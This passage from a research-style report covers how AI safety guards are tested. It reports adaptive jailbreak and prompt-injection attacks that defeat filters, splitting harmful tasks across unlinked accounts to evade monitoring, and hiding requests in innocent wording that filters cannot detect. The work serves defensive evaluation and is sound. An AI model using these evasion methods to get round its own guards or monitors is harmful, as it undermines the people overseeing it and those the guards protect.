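A developer can only find out whether such precautions work by having someone attack the finished system. The result depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how long they keep trying.

### Why static tests mislead

The attacks in a static test usually predate the guard, so nobody designed them to defeat it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had stopped almost every attack in their original published tests.

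Four of the defences were filters against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as a calendar entry. The table shows how these filters did with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model. The static test used one fixed attack from a public benchmark. The adaptive attacker was a search program that could make 800 queries per scenario and received the filter's score and verdict after each one.

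| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 71% of scenarios. Many of the successful injections did not look harmful, and a filter could hardly flag them without also flagging a lot of harmless text. Weapons questions are more distinctive, so these figures may not apply to a guard that looks for them.

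In a static test, a guard can also get credit for protection that the target model already provides. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so every filter in front of that model got a perfect score. The adaptive attacker succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini, with or without PromptGuard.

In October 2026, Lee and colleagues reported a similar drop in detection for guards against jailbreaks. They used 50 harmful prompts and first ran a standard attack that targeted only the language model, Llama 3 8B. Llama Guard 3 detected 100% of the resulting prompts and Llama Guard 4 detected 91.7%. They then extended the attack to also lower the guard's harm score, and detection fell to 2% for Llama Guard 3 and 0% for Llama Guard 4. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 99.7% to 22%.

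This attacker had full access to each guard's weights, which outsiders don't have for the guards that Anthropic and OpenAI run. The test also measured only whether the guard flagged a prompt, so it doesn't show how many of the missed prompts led to harmful answers.

Lee and colleagues' own detector, which reads the target model's first-token probabilities, fell from 100% to 48%. They suggest it is harder to fool because the attacker has to change those probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. They also say that testing with one controlled attack can't establish how the detector would do against other attacks.

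### A test with ten attempts

An adaptive test doesn't have to be expensive. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, ran theirs on a consumer graphics card and a laptop. They protected two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three ways:

- A reminder after the user's message tells the target model to decline harmful requests.
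- Marking encloses the user's message in delimiters and tells the target model to treat the contents as data.
- A layered defence uses both, then has the target model reread its own reply in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. In effect, the target model becomes its own output guard.

For the static test, the researchers sent 300 harmful prompts from a public benchmark through each defence once. For the adaptive test, they gave a third model, Mistral-7B, a description of each harmful behaviour and up to ten attempts to elicit it, stopping at the first success. After each failure, Mistral received the reply and wrote a new prompt. The same classifier judged the replies in both tests. The researchers also measured false refusals on 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording.

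| Defence | Qwen: one fixed prompt | Qwen: ten attempts | Qwen: false refusals | Llama: one fixed prompt | Llama: ten attempts | Llama: false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Marking | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

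On Llama, the reminder and marking performed about the same in the static test. Against the adaptive attacker, marking failed almost twice as often as the reminder, so a developer who relied on the static results could easily have picked the weaker defence.

The success rate of the attacker's first attempts was within 7 percentage points of the rate for the fixed prompts, and the rise came from later attempts. To find out whether the attacker was learning from the replies, Bayoumi and colleagues repeated the attack on 100 of the behaviours with Qwen, hiding the replies and telling the attacker only that each attempt had failed. It still succeeded on 41 behaviours against the layered defence, compared with 48 when it could read the replies, so most of its advantage came from trying again.

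The researchers conclude that less informative refusals are unlikely to help much. This seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' advice to hide which layer refused a request. However, Mistral is a small model and did not attack the layers one at a time, which is when knowing which layer refused matters most. With only 100 behaviours, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit from reading the replies.

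The attack took about four minutes per behaviour, or 165 hours for all eight combinations of model and defence. The attacker tended to drift towards easier goals, such as asking the model to rebut a harmful claim instead of argue for one, so the researchers had to instruct it that the reply itself must be an example of the harmful behaviour.

### What the attacker and the guard are allowed to see

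Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may have the weights, see scores as well as the final output, or see only the final output. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker at least knows how the defence works, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers the details of every defence in the system.

Testers also choose how much feedback the attacker gets. The search program in their filter tests received a numerical score, which can show that a failed attempt came close. Users of a product rarely get that much information, so the 90% figure may be somewhat pessimistic for Model Armor, a closed product from Google. But human participants in the same study didn't see the scores or know which defences they faced, and they still defeated every defence they attacked.

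The tester also decides what the guard can read, and this choice can create a benefit that would not exist in use. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the attack, prompts, defence and grader stayed the same, but the defence gave a statistically significant benefit in either three of four comparisons or none, depending on which text filled one internal slot. A stronger attacker would not reveal this problem, so the tester has to check that the guard receives exactly what it would receive in the real product.

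### The budget in queries, money and hours

An attack success rate means little without the attacker's budget. Qwen's layered defence failed on 9.7% of requests in one test and 45% in the other, and a more patient attacker would probably have succeeded more often.

Counting queries can also reveal a benefit that the success rate does not capture. In the filter tests with Gemini, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a filter and between 21 and 46 with one. The medians exclude scenarios where the attacker never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the effort required. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues think that several fresh starts would have made better use of those queries than one long run.

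They gave their attackers generous resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources it would take. In their view, a defence that falls to a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors should not count as secure. Developers still have good reason to measure the resources an attack needs. A company has a chance to notice and suspend the account if an attack needs dozens of blocked queries, but not if it works on the second try. A useful report therefore gives the success rate at several budgets, measured in queries, money and working hours.

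### One harmful answer or a universal jailbreak

Bayoumi and colleagues count an attack on a request as successful if any of the ten prompts works. The attacker can write different prompts for every request, so their 45% doesn't mean that a single method works on 45% of requests. Someone who needs many correct answers, for instance to make a weapon, would have to write new prompts for each question or find a universal jailbreak. A test that counts single answers may make a guard meant to stop people making weapons look weaker than it is in practice.

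When an agent can send email or delete files, one successful injection may do all the damage the attacker wanted, so counting single successes is the right measure.

### Grading the answers

A reply can get past every guard and still be useless to the attacker. The attacks that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues studied made the target model less accurate on hard science questions, and a grader that only checks whether a reply looks harmful would not detect this.

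A tester can instead ask a model without safeguards the same question and turn its answer into a rubric, a list of the points that a useful answer needs. If the list has ten points and the attacked model gets three of them right, the attacker has obtained 30% of the information. The tester should decide before the test what score counts as a successful attack. The unprotected model may leave out points or get them wrong, so an expert should check the rubric.

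Language models usually do the grading, and they sometimes disagree. Lee and colleagues had three other models regrade 467 replies to harmful requests, and these models agreed with the original grader on 85% to 91% of the replies. The choice of grader made little difference here, since the estimated rate of harmful answers with their detector stayed between about 2% and 3%.

Grading errors can matter more in an adaptive test because each attempt gives the grader another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a grader wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful. With one attempt per request, this adds at most one percentage point to the attack success rate. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that grading errors don't affect their comparisons because one classifier graded everything. That is reasonable when comparing defences,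 but less so when comparing one attempt with ten. Even so, a 1% error rate would explain only part of the 35-point rise for Qwen's layered defence.

An attacker that receives the grader's score may also learn to exploit the grader. In one run by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, so those scores did not measure the defence. They therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. The grader should also be a different model from the guard. Otherwise, whatever fools the guard will fool the grader too, and the grader will record a successful attack as a failure.

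### Comparing guards at equal false refusal rates

PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the four filters, but some of its advantage may come from blocking more of everything. With PIGuard, the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a filter. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary tasks or the attacker's success. These figures can't show which of the two would be better if they were equally strict.

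The solution is to set the guards' thresholds so that they all refuse the same share of harmless requests, as McKenzie and colleagues did at 15%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) compares jailbreak detectors at a false-positive rate of 5% and again at 1%, which is closer to what a product could accept. It also tests whether a threshold chosen on curated harmless prompts keeps its false-positive rate on more realistic traffic. Its attacks are published jailbreaks, so this is still a static test.

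Bayoumi and colleagues divided each defence's reduction in attack success by the false refusals it added, instead of equalising the rates. On Qwen, the reminder reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each added point of false refusals, compared with 2.9 for the layered defence. The reminder's ratio is too uncertain to guide a choice between defences, because the reminder added only 1.2 points of false refusals, which is three prompts out of 250. On Llama, the same reminder added 14.8 points, and its ratio fell to about 2.

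### What zero successes show

If no attack succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. Suppose every attempt is independent and has the same probability p of succeeding. The chance that n attempts all fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 300 failed attempts, the true success rate could therefore be as high as 1%. If it is 1%, an attacker who made another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of 300 attempts is weak evidence that a guard is safe enough for a product with millions of users.

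The same calculation shows how large a test has to be. If a failure occurs in a fraction ε of queries, a tester needs about 3/ε independent queries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that affects one query in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 queries. A tester who makes 1,000 has at most a 1% chance of seeing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) calls this situation "statistically blind". In its model, a hidden trigger causes the failure, and choosing queries adaptively doesn't help, because earlier queries give no clue to where the trigger is.

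Guards often do give clues, and when they do, the attempts are not independent. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker against Data Sentinel, a detector of prompt injections. Data Sentinel immediately rejected the early prompts. Midway through training, the attacker found a few prompts that partly worked and rapidly refined them into a successful attack. A tester who had stopped before that point would have recorded a long series of failures, and the formula would have given a reassuringly low upper bound.

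Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than they would if each attempt were independent. A single fixed prompt succeeded on 34% of requests against the unprotected Qwen model. If each of ten attempts had an independent 34% chance, the attacker would succeed on 98% of requests, but the actual rate was 74%. Some requests are much harder than others, and an attacker who has failed nine times is probably working on a hard one. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk from a patient attacker using the result of a single attempt, and has to run the longer attack.

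One remedy is to treat a whole attack campaign as a single trial. If 20 teams each attack a guard for a week and all fail, the probability that another such team would succeed could still be as high as 14%. Counting each of the teams' thousands of queries as a separate trial would seem to support a much stronger claim. The 14% figure assumes that the teams worked independently and were as skilled as the attackers the developer is worried about.

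A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling, so it doesn't show how well a guard will handle attacks unlike those in the test. Young gives an interval of 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy, but the guard's accuracy on the newly written prompts was far lower.

### Human and automated attackers

Some automated attackers need access to a guard's weights, as in the test of Llama Guard. Others use a language model to write prompts and revise them after each response, so they can also test closed systems. People can write and revise prompts in the same way. They cost more per attempt but are often more inventive.

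Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search program on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The people came from a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

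The program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and current models would probably do better.

The contest also shows that the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a guard. For one target model, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a guard and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. The guard probably didn't help the attackers. Participants earned more for shorter prompts, so many probably kept submitting trimmed versions of an attack that already worked.

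Different language models find different weaknesses. Jain, Hartmann and Li, in *Adaptive Adversaries*, had three leading models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when scored on the first turn alone, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Together, the three attackers found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacker model can miss many attacks that other models would find.

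Average results can also hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%. But in one scenario, attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. The study ran only 15 attacks per scenario on each model, so the 95% interval for Opus is wide, from 36% to 80%, but it doesn't overlap with the interval for GPT-5.4.

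### Reusing successful attacks

Developers can use the successful attacks to improve a guard, but those attacks then become another static test. Lee and colleagues collected prompts that had evaded their detector and added them to its reference examples. On similar prompts they had held back, detection rose from 42% to 93.5%, while false alarms on harmless prompts rose from 2.2% to 5.4%. They then adapted the attack to the improved detector, whose detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original detector caught only 24% in that test, so the added examples helped, but much less than they had on the held-back prompts.

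Attacks adapted to one system may also be a weak test of another. Bayoumi and colleagues took the prompts that had defeated a protected Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, and only 7% worked. A developer who tested Llama with these prompts would have thought the defence very strong, but a new attack on Llama succeeded on up to 31.3% of requests, depending on the defence.

### Inconsistent protocols

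Wang and colleagues found in their 2025 review that research on guards was fragmented. Teams often built a guard for one setting or kind of attack, commonly attacks that fit in a single message, and judged it mainly by how many jailbreaks it stopped in a particular benchmark. They frequently left out how much computing the guard used and how often it refused harmless requests.

The review proposes reporting security, efficiency and utility together. Security covers the two measures of attack success described earlier, efficiency covers the added delay and extra memory, and utility covers the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks.

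To make all results comparable, researchers would have to agree on the requests, the attacker and the budget as well as the measures. Nasr and colleagues largely followed the procedure from each defence's original paper, and they warn readers against using their success rates to rank the 12 defences.

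## How deployed guards have held up, and monitoring across many queries

Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several generations of its guards and published how often the attacks succeeded. The first guard tested was the prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. None got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

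### A week of public attacks

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying, in more than 300,000 chats. All 339 got past the first question, but for five days nobody got past the eighth.

Four participants got all eight answers on the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a fully universal jailbreak. A second case was borderline, because the participant had to feed the model parts of the last answer and rework the attack for some other questions. The other two participants' methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

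The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. The company also left the guard unchanged all week. In normal use, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered the guard and retrained it on what they found.

### Four generations of guards

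Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later ran paid tests of four systems, again with eight questions each. They counted a weakness as serious if a single attack got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Serious weaknesses | Queries | Weaknesses per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
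| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The newest system's rate is about a quarter of the oldest system's, but the number of weaknesses found is very small. The intervals in the table are based on a Poisson model, which treats weaknesses as rare, independent events. If a test finds one weakness, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives the interval in the last row, which overlaps most of the interval in the first.

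The oldest and newest systems together had 14 serious weaknesses, and the newest received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally strong, each weakness would have a 22% chance of being in the newest system, and that system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The counts alone therefore don't establish that the newest system is better.

The three newer designs all read the whole exchange, and there is somewhat better evidence that as a group they improve on the separate guards. Attackers found 8 weaknesses in them over 993,000 queries. If the newer designs were no better than the separate guards, a gap this large in their favour would occur about 4.5% of the time. But this comparison groups the systems after the results are known, and the attacks are not really independent, since one person may spend thousands of queries refining a single idea.

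The test rules also changed for the last two systems. The researchers replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Better-prepared attackers should find more weaknesses, but lower rewards for partial success may have led people to look for or report fewer of them. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

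The universal jailbreak results also suggest that the guards have improved. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours' work. One such attack worked on the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Participants in the bounty programme found none for either cascade. They spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find.

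However, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The programme had missed these in 569,000 queries, so its failure to find any for the fourth system in 198,000 queries is only weak evidence that none exist.

### An automated attack

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated attack by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, defeated Anthropic's guard with about 660,000 queries costing $330, and OpenAI's input guard for GPT-5 with about 800,000 queries costing $210. The only information the attack used from the guard was whether it flagged each query.

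These prices exclude the months the researchers spent developing the attack, which was most of the work. The researchers also used accounts exempt from bans, and they say so many flags would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. Anthropic designed its guards mainly to stop less skilled people with smaller budgets, who might struggle to reproduce the attack even from a description.

The Anthropic guard in this test protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began shadow-deploying its newest system on the same model four days later, so the institute probably defeated an earlier version.

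Even with these caveats, the result shows that hiding a guard's scores doesn't make it safe from a patient attacker. The attacker learns from every attempt, while a guard that judges each exchange separately doesn't take earlier attempts into account. But the search also produced many flags, and Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to supplement their guards with monitoring across many queries.

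### Covert tests with ordinary accounts

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible information for planning an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two gave information about building and detonating a bomb, and the other two about attacking the electrical grid. The investigators triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, deleted text and account suspensions, but got around them with common techniques.

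*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, adds that the investigators' first prompts, written in advance, failed on all four platforms. The investigators succeeded only after adapting their messages to the replies. A static test with the original prompts would have given every platform a perfect score.

Brinsa also says one company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the test had ended. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies and found that three did not meet its current policy. Both OpenAI's count and GAO's conclusion could be right, since replies that are each acceptable may together form a usable plan.

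GAO tested each platform only once and did not say which platform gave which result, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The companies say they have improved their safeguards since. The tests also provide little evidence about Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised guards, which focus on biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. For bombs and attacks on power lines, the platforms probably rely mostly on the models' own refusals and general moderation.

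In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK institute's tests, Davies reports that finding a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. The institute got past every system it tested, but for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes such increases to the effort developers put into safeguards, because more capable models were not much harder to jailbreak.

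Outside researchers have also attacked the Claude Fable models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts to get Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and the older Opus 4.8 to answer 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. The paper's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted over several attempts. These results can't show how much the guards contributed, because an attack on the whole product has to get past the model's refusals as well as its guards.

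### Counting flags on each account

The simplest way to monitor many queries together is to count each account's flagged requests. Suppose someone sends 3,000 harmless requests a month, and the guard wrongly flags 0.05% of them, about the rate at which Anthropic's newest system flagged traffic in its shadow deployment. That person would average 1.5 false flags a month. If false flags fall at random, the chance of getting ten or more in a month is about four in a million.

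An attacker searching for a jailbreak triggers far more flags than an ordinary user. If a guard flags even 1% of 660,000 queries, the attacker triggers 6,600 flags. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used the same contrast to clean their data, counting queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused, since the others might have joined the programme to use the model for something else.

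False flags concentrate on people whose work resembles the forbidden topics. At the 26% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for hard chemistry questions, a chemist would reach ten flags after asking about 40 such questions. A company that counts flags therefore needs to set different limits for different kinds of users, or have someone read the conversations before it acts.

Human review reduces errors, but it also reduces users' privacy. Even without human review, the company has to keep a record of each account's flags, which it would not need if it only blocked individual requests. Wrongly banning a user also does more harm than wrongly blocking a request, because a ban cuts off every harmless use of the account. That is a good reason to require stronger evidence for a ban.

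A banned attacker can open another account. If the limit is ten flags per account, an attacker who expects 6,600 flags needs more than 700 accounts to stay below it. This makes the attack slower and more expensive, especially if each account requires a phone number or a payment card. An attacker can also switch to another company's model. In a threat report that describes banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement, OpenAI notes that people behind such operations sometimes use different companies' models for different steps.

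### Letting the model review its own conversations

A count of flags misses whatever the guard did not detect. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check that Anthropic introduced in June. After each reply, the system prompts Claude to assess the conversation so far. Claude reports whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, the kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also rates the conversation's priority for human review and gives a one-sentence reason.

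On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. It needs little computation because the model has already processed the conversation. Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that it has helped the company improve its other classifiers.

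A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for automatic bans. Among 10 million harmless conversations, it would produce 100,000 flags, so people need the priority scores to decide which ones to read. The figures also measure agreement with another classifier, so any harm that both overlooked doesn't count as a miss. A conversation that has misled Claude into giving a harmful answer might also mislead Claude when it assesses that conversation.

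### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Some attackers set off very few flags by splitting a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this tactic worked better than the leading jailbreaks when the attacker could also use a weaker model. A monitor built for the study, which looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations, reduced misuse, but split-up tasks still often got past it.

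A monitor must also recognise the pattern in time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 simulated conversations between users and AI agents. Some contained split-up tasks and others contained prompt injections. For each harmful conversation, they marked a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. They then divided a monitor's detection rate into three parts:

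share of harmful conversations flagged = share flagged early + share flagged in time + share flagged late

In one example, an agent sends a phishing email, collects passwords and forwards the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, counts as timely. A flag at message 1 comes before the agent has done anything wrong, and one at message 71 comes too late to protect the data.

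Monitors that judged the agent's actions were very good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.95 for split-up tasks and 0.99 for prompt injections. But all 17 monitors tested were poor at flagging split-up tasks at the right moment, even though the window for doing so was typically ten messages long. A late flag can still justify a ban or provide an example for retraining, but it can't undo the harm. A company that reports only the overall detection rate will overstate how much harm its monitor prevents.

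### Linking accounts

All of this assumes that the company can tell which requests belong together. An attacker can hide this by sending each piece of a task from a different account and combining the answers elsewhere. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that no analysis of the requests can fully replace the missing information.

Their proof compares two situations. In the first, three strangers each ask a harmless question. In the second, one person asks the same three questions from three unconnected accounts and puts the answers together. In both, the company receives the same requests in the same order from the same accounts. Any monitor that relies only on this information must treat both cases alike, so it either blocks the strangers or helps the attacker.

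How many harmless users the monitor must block to stop the attack then depends on how those users behave. If those who ask such questions tend to have long-standing accounts, the monitor can be stricter with new ones. If they often use new accounts too, it has to block many harmless users. Suppose a task has four pieces and the monitor can't tell the attacker from ordinary users, so it blocks requests of this kind at random. It must block about 16% of them to stop the attack half the time, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. If the attacker can retry each blocked piece once from another new account, the attack succeeds 90% of the time at that blocking rate.

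Sun and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same work. They allowed each policy to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the policies had not been prepared for, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

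The results assume that attackers can get as many unconnected accounts as they want and that the task divides into pieces that each look acceptable. They don't apply directly to an attacker who sets off thousands of flags while searching for a jailbreak. Against that attacker, even imperfect links between accounts could help the defender, since the flags show that something is wrong.

Companies can link accounts through payment details, network addresses, timing and similar prompts, but each method makes its own errors. For example, students who share a university network may look like a single user, and their unrelated questions like parts of a harmful plan. Checks such as requiring identity documents are more reliable, but they end anonymous use and shut out people who can't or won't provide them. Sun and colleagues also suggest making new identities harder to create or controlling how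 people can use the answers, but these measures limit access for ordinary users as well.

### Retraining on new attacks

When monitoring uncovers a new attack, the developer can train the guard to recognise it. Anthropic reports that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute found universal jailbreaks tailored to its defences, including some that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and that it used these jailbreaks to improve its filters.

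The fastest public example is the new guard for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had ready within three weeks of suspending the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports a block rate of over 99%, but the test used a known technique, so it doesn't show how the guard would handle a variation designed to evade it. When Lee and colleagues adapted the attack to the detector they had retrained, its detection rate fell by half.

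Retraining can still be worthwhile if finding the next weakness takes the attacker more effort than closing it takes the developer. After each retraining, the developer also has to check whether false refusals have risen, as they did for Fable 5. Developers can train guards on generated text, as Anthropic did with its original ones, but using examples from real attacks can raise privacy concerns because they may contain users' conversations. The training data can also include harmless requests that a monitor misjudged, and the guard would then learn to block them.

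### Paying people to report weaknesses

A bug bounty can alert a developer to an attack before anyone uses it to cause harm. It raises few privacy concerns, because participants agree to have their attempts recorded. Anthropic's programme requires them to document how they developed an attack and to accept its terms for storing the data.

Grading the reports takes care. In the public challenge, the automatic grader refused to assess about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic found that running the grader again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Reports also vary in importance, since one attack may yield a single answer while another may yield answers across a whole subject. Anthropic and its partners in Project Glasswing have drafted a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

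A bounty attracts only people willing to report what they find. Someone who wants to misuse the model has no reason to do so, and a reward of $35,000 may not tempt a specialist who could earn more elsewhere. Government testers can find some of the weaknesses that bounties miss if they get access early enough. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. Fable 5.1 uses the same underlying model, so the institute also had no chance to find its weaknesses before the public could use it.

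## A proof that some filters must fail

When testers find a weakness, the developer can usually train the guard to catch it, but not always. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are language models that no prompt filter can protect if it has much less computing power than the model, because it cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

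### A message that takes time to open

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a known amount of computation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get n, and picks a starting number r. The recipient squares r and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, then does the same to the result, t times in all. This gives the key that decrypts the message:

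s = r^(2^t) mod n

The sender knows p and q, which allows a shortcut. They first compute a much smaller exponent, e, and then use it to get the same key:

e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and s = r^e mod n

Suppose p is 7, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 77. The recipient's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The sender divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 and gets a remainder of 4, so the key is 2^4, which is also 16. In a real puzzle, n has hundreds of digits and t might be a billion, but the shortcut still takes only a few thousand multiplications.

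Extra processors don't help the recipient, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that a recipient without the primes has no shortcut, but decades of experience support the assumption. A large quantum computer would break this version. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their theorem covers these puzzles.

### From the puzzle to the theorem

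Suppose the target model can carry out t steps and the guard can carry out far fewer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that takes t steps to open. To anyone who can't open it, the puzzle looks like a string of random bits.
2. The attacker turns these bits into an innocent-looking prompt. A program that imitates ordinary users picks each word partly at random, and the attacker replaces its random numbers with the puzzle.
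3. The guard reads the prompt. Without opening the puzzle, it cannot distinguish this prompt from the program's ordinary ones, so it must either let the prompt through or block harmless prompts too.
4. The target model works out which bits produced the wording, opens the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

The last step works only if the wording preserves every bit. Suppose a word has a one-in-four chance of coming next, and the bits 00 select it while 01, 10 and 11 select something else. If something else appears, a reader can't tell which of the three patterns was used. Ball and colleagues carry the leftover randomness into the next choice of word, so the model can eventually recover all of it.

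Formally, take any language model M and any source G of sufficiently varied harmless prompts. The theorem states that there is an altered model M′ and an attacker's prompt generator G′ with three properties:

- When a prompt from G′ hides a harmful request, M′ answers almost exactly as M would answer the request itself.
- On prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
- No guard that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell prompts from G′ and G apart much better than by guessing.

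The constant ε lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how secure the puzzle is. The harmless prompts have to be varied enough to hide a puzzle in them. The theorem would not apply to a service that accepted only a short list of approved prompts, but such a service would not be very useful as a chatbot.

### What the theorem means for real models

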